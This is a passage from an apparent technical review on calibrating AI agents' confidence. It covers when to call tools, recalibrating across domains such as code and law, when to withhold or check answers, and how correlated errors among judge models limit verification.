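In the main experiments, both β values were 0.5. A right answer then earns between 1 and 1.5 points and a wrong one between −0.5 and 0, so a right answer always earns more than a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence. When the two β values are equal, as they are here, the model maximises its expected reward by reporting the actual probability that its answer is right.

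| Natural Questions | Accuracy: ordinary reward | New reward | ECE: ordinary reward | New reward | AUROC: ordinary reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.1% | 45.5% | 0.528 | 0.303 | 0.600 | 0.699 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1% | 69.3% | 0.363 | 0.238 | 0.563 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.7% | 45.5% | 0.452 | 0.272 | 0.634 | 0.724 |

The new reward improved both calibration and ranking with little or no loss of accuracy, although an ECE of 0.24 to 0.30 is still high. It also lowered the code agent's ECE from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024 and from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500. When the search agents switched from the copy of Wikipedia to live web search, all three still had a lower ECE with the new reward than with the ordinary one, but two of them ranked their answers less well.

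An independent test by Xu and colleagues was less favourable. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with the same reward and tested it on eight sets of questions. Average ECE was 0.300, compared with 0.518 after ordinary training, but accuracy was also lower, at 33.5% compared with 37.0%. ECE was higher than after ordinary training on two of the sets, including TriviaQA, where it was 0.424 compared with 0.270. Xu and colleagues were comparing the reward with their own method, so they may have put less effort into making the reward work well.

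The trained models' confidence may also be cruder than their ECE suggests. In both papers, the models' ECE and Brier scores are often almost identical, such as 0.303 on both measures for the 3-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions. The two scores match when a model gives every answer a confidence of either 0 or 100%, so these models may have learned to sort answers into two groups. That helps in deciding which answers to reject, but it doesn't distinguish a 60% chance of success from a 90% chance, and the difference can determine whether another search is worthwhile.

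### When a tool is worth its cost

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability $p_0$ without a tool and $p_1$ with it. Success is worth *V*, failure is worth nothing, and using the tool costs *c* in money or time. The agent can expect to earn $p_0V$ without the tool and $p_1V - c$ with it, so it should use the tool when

$$(p_1 - p_0)\,V > c$$

If success is worth 20 and the tool costs 1, the tool must raise the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points.

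| | Success without the tool | With the tool | Expected gain | Cost | Use the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar question | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.2 | 1 | No |
| Unfamiliar question | 0.40 | 0.75 | 7.0 | 1 | Yes |
| What an overconfident agent believes about the unfamiliar question | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1 | No |

The overconfident agent skips the tool and loses 6 points on average, the gain of 7 minus the cost of 1.

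Overconfidence doesn't always lead to a bad decision, because the rule depends on the difference between the probabilities of success with and without the tool. If an agent believed these were 0.60 without it and 0.95 with it, both estimates would be too high by 0.20, but it would still use the tool. The usual danger is that an agent overrates its memory so much that it expects little benefit from the tool. It can expect to gain at most $(1-p_0)V$ from any tool. In Alrajeh's study, models reported an average confidence of 0.91 in fabricated legal citations. At that confidence the maximum gain is 1.8 points, so an agent would refuse any search costing 2 points, however good the database.

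An agent can also search too much. If it becomes more confident whenever it searches, it may overestimate what the next search will add and keep searching after the results have stopped helping.

If a wrong answer does harm *L* and the agent always answers, the rule changes, and the tool is worth using when $(p_1-p_0)(V+L) > c$. With *L* at 80, even the rise from 0.95 to 0.96 just offsets a *c* of 1. A tool can also be useful without producing a right answer. For example, a search that reveals a statute's repeal may lead the agent to withhold a wrong answer, even if the agent can't find the current law.

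Measured success rates are a better basis for deciding when to call tools than an agent's own estimates. In the legal research tests by Drozdov and colleagues, tools raised Claude Opus 4.8's share of fully correct answers by about 34 percentage points. If a fully correct answer is worth 20 points, that's a gain of about 6.8 points per question, or about 0.24 for each of its 29 tool calls. Kimi K2.6 gained only 2.5 points from 112 calls, or about 0.02 per call. These averages don't show when an agent should stop, since the first few calls may provide most of the benefit. To find out, researchers could record the answer an agent would give after 5, 10 and 20 calls.

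### Whether the agent is making the right call

An agent may also choose the wrong tool or give it the wrong input. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that is asked to remove a file called slash.txt and instead issues a command that deletes everything on the computer. Looking up the wrong tennis player is a similar mistake but does much less harm.

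Their method, model-internal confidence estimation (MICE), looks at how a language model arrives at a tool call. The model processes text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B), and the last layer determines the output. MICE works out what text each earlier layer would have produced and measures how similar it is to the final call. Roughly the first two-thirds of the layers mostly produce apparent nonsense, and later layers get closer to the final call. Subramani and colleagues suspected that a call that takes shape gradually is more trustworthy than one that changes sharply in the last few layers.

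They combined these similarity scores with the probability the model assigned to the call, then trained a small classifier to predict whether the call was right. The training data had 1,500 labelled calls to 50 tools.

To judge whether these estimates lead to good decisions, they gave the agent 1 point for making a right call, subtracted *k* points for a wrong one, and gave nothing for not acting. As with the penalty Vempala proposes for errors on benchmarks, it pays to act only when the probability *p* of being right is high enough:

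$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

The agent should therefore make a call when its confidence is above 0.1 if *k* is 1/9, above 0.5 if *k* is 1, and above 0.9 if *k* is 9. It could use the 0.1 threshold for a web search and the 0.9 threshold for deleting files.

Subramani and colleagues tested MICE on three Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models' raw probabilities were poorly calibrated, with errors of 0.184 to 0.312 on a smoothed version of ECE. MICE and two simpler corrections all reduced the error to 0.05 or less, but the best version of MICE led to better decisions. It scored significantly higher than the simpler corrections for all three models when *k* was 1, and for two of the three when *k* was 9. When *k* was 1/9, the methods did about equally well because nearly every call was worth making. At the higher values of *k*, the simpler corrections scored close to zero, the same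 as an agent that never acts, because they were calibrated on average but rarely identified a call that was safe to make.

MICE did only about as well on tools missing from its training data as the simpler corrections did on tools included in theirs. Its most useful input by far was the probability the model assigned to the call, so the model's layers added less than the method's complexity might suggest. The study used one artificial dataset and counted a call as right only if it exactly matched the reference. MICE also needs access to a model's internals, which the companies behind many leading models don't provide.

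MICE estimates whether a tool call is correct, not whether its result will be useful. For example, an agent can send a correct query to a legal database that doesn't contain the relevant decision.

### Choosing tools for architecture and law

One agent, discussed earlier, recommends splitting an online shop's ordering service, and another researches a small country's tenancy law. The probabilities and costs in the table are invented, and a right answer is worth 20 in every row.

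| Question | Tool | Right without it | Right with it | Expected gain | Cost | Use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the new services depend on each other in a cycle? | Dependency analysis | 0.80 | 0.99 | 3.8 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Will they meet the response-time target? | Load test on a prototype | 0.70 | 0.95 | 5.0 | 8 | No |
| Will the teams be able to release independently? | Web search for other companies' experience | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.4 | 1 | No |
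| When must a landlord return a deposit? | Search of official legislation | 0.40 | 0.75 | 7.0 | 1 | Yes |
| Is that rule still in force? | Search for later amendments | 0.75 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 1 | Yes |

The load test isn't worth running here, but it would be if a right answer were worth 100, as it might be for a decision that takes months to undo. The web search about releases adds little because other companies' teams and systems differ from the shop's. Asking the engineers who run the invoicing job would probably be more useful than any tool in the table.

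An agent working on software architecture can verify some claims with tools, but each result covers only what the tool checked. A load test based on last year's traffic doesn't show how the services will cope with this year's holiday sales. The agent should therefore estimate the chance that its answer to the original question is right, which may be much lower than the chance that the test result is accurate.

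Legal research relies more on evidence tools. A search can return a statute's text, but someone still has to judge whether it supports the advice. If the search misses the governing authority, the agent may confidently rely on a similar one, as generative models often did in *Commit or Abstain?*. The agent should account for this when estimating its chance of success with the tool, especially where the database is incomplete.

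But each field uses both kinds of tool. In law, a program can check whether a quotation matches a court judgment word for word, and in software architecture, an agent may read blog posts recommending a popular design. So it makes more sense to choose a tool for each claim than to set one policy for architecture and another for law.

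## Correcting confidence and carrying the correction to a new domain

A rule for when to call a tool works only if the probabilities in it are roughly right, and agents' own estimates are usually too high. A team that has recorded how often its agent was right at each level of confidence can use those records to replace the agent's stated confidence with a more accurate estimate. This is called recalibration, and it doesn't require changing the agent. But the records come from particular tasks, and the team may want to use the agent on different ones.

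### How a correction works

The simplest corrections adjust the log-odds of a probability *p*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a fitted number *T*. If *T* is 2, a confidence of 99% becomes 91% and 80% becomes 67%.

Temperature scaling can pull confidence towards 50% but can't push it past. It therefore can't fix an agent that is 90% confident in answers that are right 30% of the time. Platt scaling can, because it adds a second number that shifts every forecast up or down:

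$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

Kaddour and colleagues used this method on coding agents, but applied it to raw forecasts instead of the log-odds used here. A third method, isotonic regression, fits any curve that never falls as raw confidence rises.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested such corrections on five small open models and three sets of mathematics questions. One of their confidence signals was the probability a model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. For DeepSeek-R1-8B on the GSM8K set, Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of this signal from 0.315 to 0.016. But the fitted *a* was only 0.054, so a raw confidence of 50% became 61% and one of 99% became 67%. After the correction, the confidence for nearly every answer was close to 65%, the model's overall accuracy.

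No correction of this kind can improve the ranking of answers. As long as *a* is positive, Platt scaling keeps them in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same.

### When the base rate changes

Suppose an agent flags some of its answers as "high confidence". In one domain, 60% of all its answers are right, and 90% of the flagged ones are. The odds of being right are therefore 1.5 (60 to 40) for all answers and 9 (90 to 10) for flagged answers, so the flag multiplies the odds by 6. This multiplier is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the flag is among right answers than among wrong ones.

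Now the agent moves to a domain where it gets only 30% of answers right. If the flag is still six times more common among right answers, the odds become

$$6 \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 2.57$$

which is a probability of 72%. A correction fitted in the first domain would still report 90%.

If the likelihood ratio stays the same, the team can keep *a* and change *b* by the difference in log-odds between the two base rates, instead of fitting a new correction. Here the difference is −1.25, and subtracting 1.25 from the log-odds of 90% gives 72% again.

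Results from Ma and colleagues provide a check on how well this works, because they fitted *a* and *b* separately on GSM8K and on GSMHard, a harder set of mathematics questions. If only the base rate had changed, *b* should have fallen by as much as the log-odds of success.

| | Right on GSM8K | Right on GSMHard | Change in log-odds of success | Change in *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 35% | −2.16 | −2.22 |
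| Llama 3.2 3B | 78% | 26% | −2.29 | −2.43 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 70% | −1.86 | −1.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 65% | 32% | −1.37 | −1.75 |
| Qwen3 8B | 96% | 81% | −1.68 | −2.92 |

The base rate accounts for nearly all of the change in the first three models, but much less in Qwen3 8B. Adjusting Qwen3 8B's correction for the base rate alone would have left the model too confident.

The likelihood ratio can change as well, and this matters more in unfamiliar law. If the flag were only twice as common among right answers as among wrong ones, a flagged answer would have a 46% chance of being right at a base rate of 30%. Alrajeh's test of legal citations suggests that the ratio can be even lower. The models gave 82 of their 90 fabricated citations a confidence of at least 0.8. Even if every correct answer had also reached 0.8, that level of confidence would have been only 1.1 times as common among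 correct answers as among fabrications. If 30% of a set of citations were correct and the rest fabricated, accepting only those with a confidence of at least 0.8 would raise the share of correct ones to 32% at most.

### Corrections moved without adjustment

Ma and colleagues also applied corrections fitted on one set of questions, unchanged, to the other. For Llama 3.1 8B, with isotonic regression and the probabilities of the words in the final answer, the ECE was roughly as follows.

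| | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on GSMHard |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Correction from the same set | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Correction from the other set | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The correction from the easier set improved calibration on the harder set because it lowered confidence, though not nearly enough. Applied to the easier questions, the correction from the harder set lowered confidence far too much and made calibration worse than no correction.

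Moving a correction to another model can do even more damage. Applying Qwen3 4B's temperature to Llama's answers on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE by 0.658, to about 0.82. Llama got 82% of those questions right, so this is the error we would expect if the corrected confidence were close to zero on every answer. A team that replaces its agent's model should therefore fit the correction again, even if the work hasn't changed.

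### How many labelled cases a new domain needs

To adjust for a new base rate, a team has to measure it. If the agent is right with probability *r*, the 95% margin of error from *n* independent cases is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 cases and about 7 with 200, since halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

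The uncertainty carries over into the corrected confidence. Suppose the agent gets 30% of the sample right, and the flag still has a likelihood ratio of 6.

| Labelled cases | Plausible base rate | What the flag could mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17% to 43% | 56% to 82% |
| 200 | 24% to 36% | 65% to 77% |

These ranges hold only if the team knows the likelihood ratio. Checking the ratio takes more cases, because only some of them are flagged. If a fifth are, 200 cases include 40 flagged ones, and the share of those that are right has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The ranking is just as hard to measure. If 50 cases, half of them right, give an AUROC of 0.7, the true value could easily be from about 0.55 to 0.85.

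Ma and colleagues found that 50 labelled examples improved calibration considerably. Fewer were enough on the harder set, where a random sample contains more confident errors to learn from. A sample from an easy set may contain almost no errors. On a third set, SVAMP, Qwen3 4B got 94% of the questions right. Its fitted *a* was −0.30, which may well be noise, but it meant that the correction gave less confidence to the answers the model was surer of.

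They suggest choosing more of the examples the model got wrong. This would make better use of a lawyer's time but also make the agent look less accurate than it is, so the team would have to adjust *b* to reflect the real base rate.

### Using the whole run

An agent's run contains more information than its final confidence. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, developed a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which predicts success from the token probabilities at every step. It summarises each run in 48 numbers:

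- 19 describe how confidence changes between steps and between neighbouring words.
- 14 describe the first and last steps.
- 10 describe how much confidence varies within a step.
- 5 describe the run's length and how its text is spread across steps.

A logistic model multiplies each number by a fitted weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. One version drops numbers that contribute little. The researchers kept the model simple because labelled runs are expensive, and with 100 to 400 runs its errors were smaller and varied less than those of neural networks.

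They tested the method on eight benchmarks. SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA contain factual questions, some of which require combining several facts. MATH500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) cover mathematics and expert knowledge. GAIA contains tasks for a general assistant, which may involve planning, browsing websites and reading documents. The agent could search the web and run Python code. In the main tests it used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the answers, and its marks matched those of human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample.

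| | ECE: SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE | AUROC: SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.454 | 0.656 | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.614 |
| Last step's token probabilities, temperature-scaled | 0.071 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.698 | 0.610 | 0.628 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 |

The fairest comparison is with the middle row, since both methods learned from labelled outcomes. On SimpleQA they were about equally well calibrated, but the new method ranked runs better. Unlike Platt scaling, it can improve the ranking because it draws on information that the original signal lacked. On HLE, most of the improvement was in the average level of confidence. Temperature scaling probably failed there because the agent rarely succeeded and a temperature can't lower confidence below 50%.

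The method works only where the provider releases token probabilities.

### Moving the method to new tasks

When Zhang and colleagues trained the method on one benchmark and used it on another, it sometimes worked well and sometimes failed badly.

| Trained on, then tested on | ECE: trained on the test's own subject | Transferred | AUROC: trained on the test's own subject | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
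| SimpleQA, HotpotQA | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.729 | 0.732 |
| MMLU-Pro, HLE | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| SimpleQA, GPQA | 0.102 | 0.304 | 0.706 | 0.629 |

In the transfer from MMLU-Pro to HLE, the ranking was preserved but the probabilities became useless. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how the agent reasons about multiple-choice and open questions. The lower success rate on HLE is a simpler explanation for most of the problem, and a few dozen labelled cases could have corrected for it. In the transfer from SimpleQA to GPQA, the ranking also got worse, and adjusting the base rate would not have restored it.

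In their most ambitious test, they trained one general version on seven benchmarks together and applied it to the 165 tasks of the eighth, GAIA. This version had a lower ECE than one trained on GAIA itself, and they suggest it could serve as a universal reliability layer for agents. The result looks less impressive when compared with the results of versions trained on single benchmarks.

| Trained on | ECE on GAIA | AUROC on GAIA |
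|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 0.142 | 0.686 |
| The other seven benchmarks | 0.118 | 0.647 |
| GPQA only | 0.134 | 0.537 |
| MMLU-Pro only | 0.204 | 0.679 |

The version trained only on GPQA also had a lower ECE than GAIA's own, presumably because its average forecast happened to be close to GAIA's success rate. But its forecasts barely separated successes from failures. The MMLU-Pro version would be much more useful for deciding which runs to check, despite having the worst ECE in the table.

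The general version's Brier score on GAIA was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by reporting 50% for every task. The difference in ECE between the general version and GAIA's own version is also small for a test of 165 tasks, where the success rate alone could be off by 7 or 8 points.

GAIA's tasks are longer and more varied than those in the training benchmarks, but the test used the same agent, underlying model and marking method. A plot of the 48 numbers shows GAIA's runs partly overlapping with those from the other benchmarks. A research agent looking for a small country's tenancy law would also face sparse databases and sources in another language, which none of the eight benchmarks was designed to test.

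### Training an agent to forecast its success

Developers can instead train the agent itself to report its confidence more accurately. Xuan and colleagues did this for search agents by rewarding accurate confidence in the final answer. The October 2026 study *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* rewards it at every step of a task. Its agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, acts in text-based environments such as ALFWorld, a simulated household. After each action, the agent reports how likely the whole attempt is to succeed.

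During training, the agent makes six attempts at each task. If an attempt's outcome is *Y* (1 for success and 0 for failure), the calibration reward for a step with confidence *c* is 1 − (*c* − *Y*)². The squared term is the error used in the Brier score, so the agent earns the most reward on average by reporting its true chance of success.

In ALFWorld, this training reduced ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115 in the four versions tested, without lowering the agent's success rate. Much of the reduction came from learning the base rate: 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, while always reporting 5.7% would have scored 0.054.

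The agents also learned to better distinguish attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. Among the most confident tenth of reports from the first three steps, 56% to 66% came from successful attempts, compared with 49% before training. AUROC at the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action, rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700.

The agents got better at recognising which tasks they would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. No version met the study's preset target for telling attempts apart. Such an agent could hand over a hard legal question at the start, but it couldn't say which of two memos on that question was better.

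The results in other environments were mixed. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training helped the agent distinguish between attempts at the same task, but only in the first few steps. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent succeeded too rarely for the live test to be conclusive. Training on recorded WebShop runs raised AUROC from 0.462 to 0.850. A predictor using only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.799. But the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.811 after the study removed the part those two could explain, so it reflected much more than how far along a run was.

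The study trained a separate agent for each environment. Its results show that the method can work in more than one environment, but they don't show that confidence learned in a simulated household would be reliable in a simulated shop.

### From mathematics to code and back

Fan, Gao and colleagues tested transfer directly in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (September 2026). They trained Qwen3-8B on either mathematics or programming problems and then tested it on both. The model worked without tools.

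The method, called CREDO, adds two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, and measures confidence as the first token's share of their combined probability. Training can adjust this share directly, whereas a written number earns a reward only after the model has chosen it. Written numbers also tend to repeat. On the programming tests, one model trained to write its confidence used only 12 distinct values, while CREDO produced 932, which gives a user many more places to set a threshold.

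CREDO trains confidence towards the average of an attempt's outcome and the share of eight attempts at the same question that succeeded. This pulls confidence towards the model's overall success rate on the question. If the model solves a question 40% of the time and a particular attempt has a 90% chance of being right, the confidence that best fits this target is about 68%. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this bias but accept it because averaging makes training steadier.

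The table compares CREDO with ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, and with two earlier methods, RLCR and DCPO, which reward accurate written confidence.

| ECE | Tested on code: trained on code | Trained on mathematics | Tested on mathematics: trained on mathematics | Trained on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.182 | 0.315 | 0.199 | 0.335 |
| RLCR | 0.075 | 0.228 | 0.159 | 0.170 |
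| DCPO | 0.153 | 0.330 | 0.217 | 0.205 |
| CREDO | 0.064 | 0.138 | 0.103 | 0.117 |

Some of the benefit transferred. The untrained model had an ECE of 0.418 on code, so CREDO trained on mathematics removed about two-thirds of the calibration error without any programming problems in its training data. But its ECE was still twice that of the version trained on code.

RLCR's ECE on code tripled when it trained on mathematics instead of code, while its AUROC fell only from 0.815 to 0.792. The change of domain again harmed the ranking less than the probabilities. The model also solved fewer of the programming problems, 50% instead of 55%, but that drop is too small to explain most of the calibration error. After its own change of domain, CREDO's calibration error was largest on hard problems. Its ECE was 0.062 on an easy set, where it solved 85% of the problems, and 0.178 on a set where it solved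 40%.

The ranking doesn't always transfer, even between mathematics and code. CREDO's AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.933 to 0.855 when it was trained on code, although its ECE hardly changed.

### Decision models

CREDO's pair of tokens works like a small decision model with two options, right and wrong. A law firm that sets a threshold on a decision model's probabilities also has to allow for the base rate.

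*Commit or Abstain?*, for example, removed the right holding from about 31% of its questions. Suppose a decision model is well calibrated on that mix and gives a 50% chance that none of the options is right. If the right authority is missing from only 5% of a firm's questions, the same signal corresponds to only about a 10% chance that no option is right. A threshold tuned on the benchmark would send the firm's lawyers many questions that the model could have answered.

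### From code to unfamiliar law

Mathematics and code are closer to each other than either is to little-known law. Both benefit from careful step-by-step reasoning, and a computer can mark the answers, which allowed Fan and colleagues to train on 9,500 problems in each subject. A model that has learned to detect weak reasoning in a proof may also detect it in a program. But a model can cite the wrong article number from a Saudi statute without any weak reasoning, because it may have recalled the number incorrectly. None of these studies tested whether training on mathematics or code helps a model detect such recall errors.

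A firm that wants to use a coding agent with corrected confidence on a new country's law could start by having a local lawyer mark 200 of the agent's legal answers. If the agent is still more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones, the firm can adjust the correction to the new base rate and use it. If the agent is about equally confident in both, the firm needs a different signal, such as whether each cited article matches the official text.

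Teams working on software architecture seldom have even those 200 answers. A team could use a correction derived from its agent's coding record, since that work has already been tested. But judging whether a design suits a company is different from judging whether a patch passes its tests, and nobody has checked that an agent's confidence means the same thing for both.

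## Deciding how much to verify in each domain

Once a team has a corrected probability that an answer is right, it can use the answer, check it first or withhold it. The best choice depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do, so the same agent may need far more checking in one domain than in another.

### When to withhold an answer

In selective prediction, a system answers some questions and withholds its answers to the rest. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) gives the two usual measures as coverage (the share of questions the system answers) and risk (its average loss on those questions). If the system's confidence ranks its answers well, withholding the least confident ones lowers risk but also lowers coverage.

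The best rule for withholding goes back to C. K. Chow in 1957. Suppose an error costs *L*, withholding an answer costs *K*, and a right answer costs nothing. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. The system should therefore answer only when

$$(1-p)L < K, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 1 - \frac{K}{L}$$

If an error costs 100 and passing the question to an expert costs 20, the agent should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

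The earlier thresholds for benchmark scores and tool calls included no penalty for not answering. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds one. A right answer earns 1 point, an error loses *L* points, and refusing an answerable question loses *C* points, so the model should answer when its probability of being right, *p*, is at least (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*). When *L* is 9, a refusal penalty of 2 lowers the threshold from 90% to 70%.

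Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, applied Chow's rule to agents that answer questions by querying a database of hospital records. A separate monitor read each run and estimated the chance that the answer was right. When a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gained, the monitor reduced the share of questions GPT-4o answered from 84% to 55%, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 54% to 69%. When a wrong answer lost nine times as many points, the agents rarely reached the required 90% chance of being right, so the system withheld nearly everything. GPT-4o still scored better with the monitor, averaging +0.03 points per question compared with −3.02 without it.

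An agent can have two reasons to withhold an answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity, where several answers fit the case, from novelty, where the model had little or no similar training data. Many architecture questions are ambiguous, and an obscure tenancy rule is an example of novelty. Chow's rule works in both cases, but only if *p* is accurate.

### When to check an answer

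A team can also check an answer before using it. Suppose a check costs *c* and catches a share *d* of errors, which the team then corrects. Without the check, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. With it, the team pays *c* and still suffers the errors that the check misses, for a total of *c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*. The check is worth making when

$$(1-p)\,d\,L > c$$

Here *p* must be the corrected probability. Suppose an agent reports 95% confidence both that an online shop's new services have no cyclic dependency and that a landlord in a small country must return a deposit within 14 days. For both claims, *L* is 100, *d* is 0.8 and *c* is 5. These numbers are illustrative, and the accuracies could just as well be reversed.

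| | Stated confidence | True accuracy | Loss the check prevents | Cost of the check | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cyclic dependency | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Deposit deadline | 0.95 | 0.40 | 48 | 5 | +43 |

A team that relied on stated confidence would expect each check to save 4, so it would skip both. With these costs, a check is worth making whenever the true accuracy is below 93.75%.

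Checks also flag right answers, and someone then has to spend time on a problem that doesn't exist. If a check flags a share *a* of right answers and each false alarm costs *F*, the rule becomes

$$(1-p)\,d\,L > c + p\,a\,F$$

With *a* at 0.1 and *F* at 20, false alarms add 1.9 to the cost of checking the dependency claim and 0.8 to the cost of checking the deadline. They add more where the agent is usually right, because there are more correct answers to flag by mistake. Including them lowers the threshold for checking, which is now worthwhile only when accuracy is below about 91.5%.

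*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured *d* for ten agents that tested their own solutions to command-line tasks. The agents' checks caught 61% of wrong solutions and passed 90% of right ones. But the agents repaired only 49% of the errors they caught, so checking and repairing removed about 30% of all errors. With *d* at 0.3, a check on the deposit deadline would prevent a loss of 18 instead of 48.

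A stronger check is worth the extra effort only if it catches enough additional errors. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for choosing between levels of checking. Raising *d* from 0.8 to 0.9 would save another 6 on the deposit deadline but only 0.5 on the dependency claim.

Sometimes it is best to skip the check and go straight to an expert. Of 100 answers that are each 40% likely to be right, the check above catches 48 of the 60 errors and wrongly flags 4 of the 40 right answers. The team could send only the 52 flagged answers to an expert who is always right, but 12 of the 48 answers that passed would still be wrong.

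| Average cost per answer | Expert costs 50 | Expert costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Use the answer unchecked | 60 | 60 |
| Check, then send flagged answers to the expert | 43 | 27.4 |
| Send every answer to the expert | 50 | 20 |

With the cheaper expert, the check isn't worth making because an answer that passes still carries an expected loss of 25, which is more than the expert's fee. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves more generally that an imperfect check is useful only for a middle range of stakes. Below that range the agent should act whatever the result, and above it the risk is too high to act even if the check passes.

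### Matching the check to the claim

The share of errors a check catches depends on the kind of error. Confirming that a cited article exists, for instance, would have caught few of the wrong Saudi citations in Alrajeh's test.

| Claim | Check | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The new services return the right results | Automated tests | Cases for which nobody wrote a test |
| They meet the response-time target | Load trial | Slowdowns under traffic unlike the trial's |
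| They work for real customers | Staged, reversible rollout | Faults that appear only at full scale, and costs that build up over years |
| The cited authority exists | Search of an official database | A real authority that says something else |
| It is still in force | Search for amendments and later decisions | Changes that haven't reached the database |
| It applies in this jurisdiction | Comparison of the court or legislature with the user's location | Exceptions that depend on facts the user left out |
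| It supports the advice | Reading the relevant passage | Contrary authority that the search never found |

The architecture checks don't compare the design with an alternative, and the legal checks can miss a more important authority that the agent overlooked. Finding such an authority requires a fresh search, preferably by someone who hasn't seen the agent's answer.

A staged rollout also limits the damage from an error. If engineers release the new services to 5% of customers first and can switch back quickly, a fault might cost 5 instead of 100. A separate check costing 5 then isn't worth making, even if the design has only a 40% chance of working. This depends on someone monitoring the release and on the change being reversible, which it wouldn't be if the engineers deleted the old database. Legal work offers fewer chances for small, reversible trials. For example, a client who misses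 an appeal deadline may have no way to undo it.

Code should handle any check it can settle. According to *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a team wastes money on every call if it uses a language model for such a check, but if it uses code for a question that needs judgement, it misses violations without warning and repeats the mistake every time the check runs.

The second mistake can let errors through too. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) gave two language models reports about computer networks, some of which contained a planted defect, such as an outdated snapshot of the network. Both models accepted all 24 defective reports. A simple program written to find the four kinds of planted defect rejected all 24, but it couldn't have recognised any other kind.

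### What a second model adds

A second model is useful only if it catches errors that the first check missed. In the deposit example, a quarter of the answers that passed were wrong. If a second model also caught 80% of errors, and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, it would prevent an average loss of 20 on each passed answer.

Strong models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right about 92% of the time on a general set. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. The researchers estimate how many independent judges would provide as much information as *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

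$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The answer is about 1.4 for those three models and 3.5 for ten judges built from five smaller open models, whose average correlation was 0.21.

The same correlation would greatly reduce the value of the second check in the deposit example. If two checks each miss 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.56, the second misses about 65% of what the first missed. It would prevent a loss of about 9 on each passed answer instead of 20, which is still more than its cost of 5. A third check would add even less. These figures are only a rough guide, because Hossain and colleagues didn't test models on legal citations or software designs.

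Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones made the errors more independent, raising the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but this didn't guarantee a better verdict. The larger group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group did best.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), an older and larger comparison, found the same pattern in 71 models answering multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

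Using a different kind of model may not help either. The agreement gate described earlier successfully paired a generative model with a decision model, but in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), generative models grading work against written criteria repeated nearly all of a decision model's confident errors. Passing work from one kind of judge to the other improved the grades only slightly.

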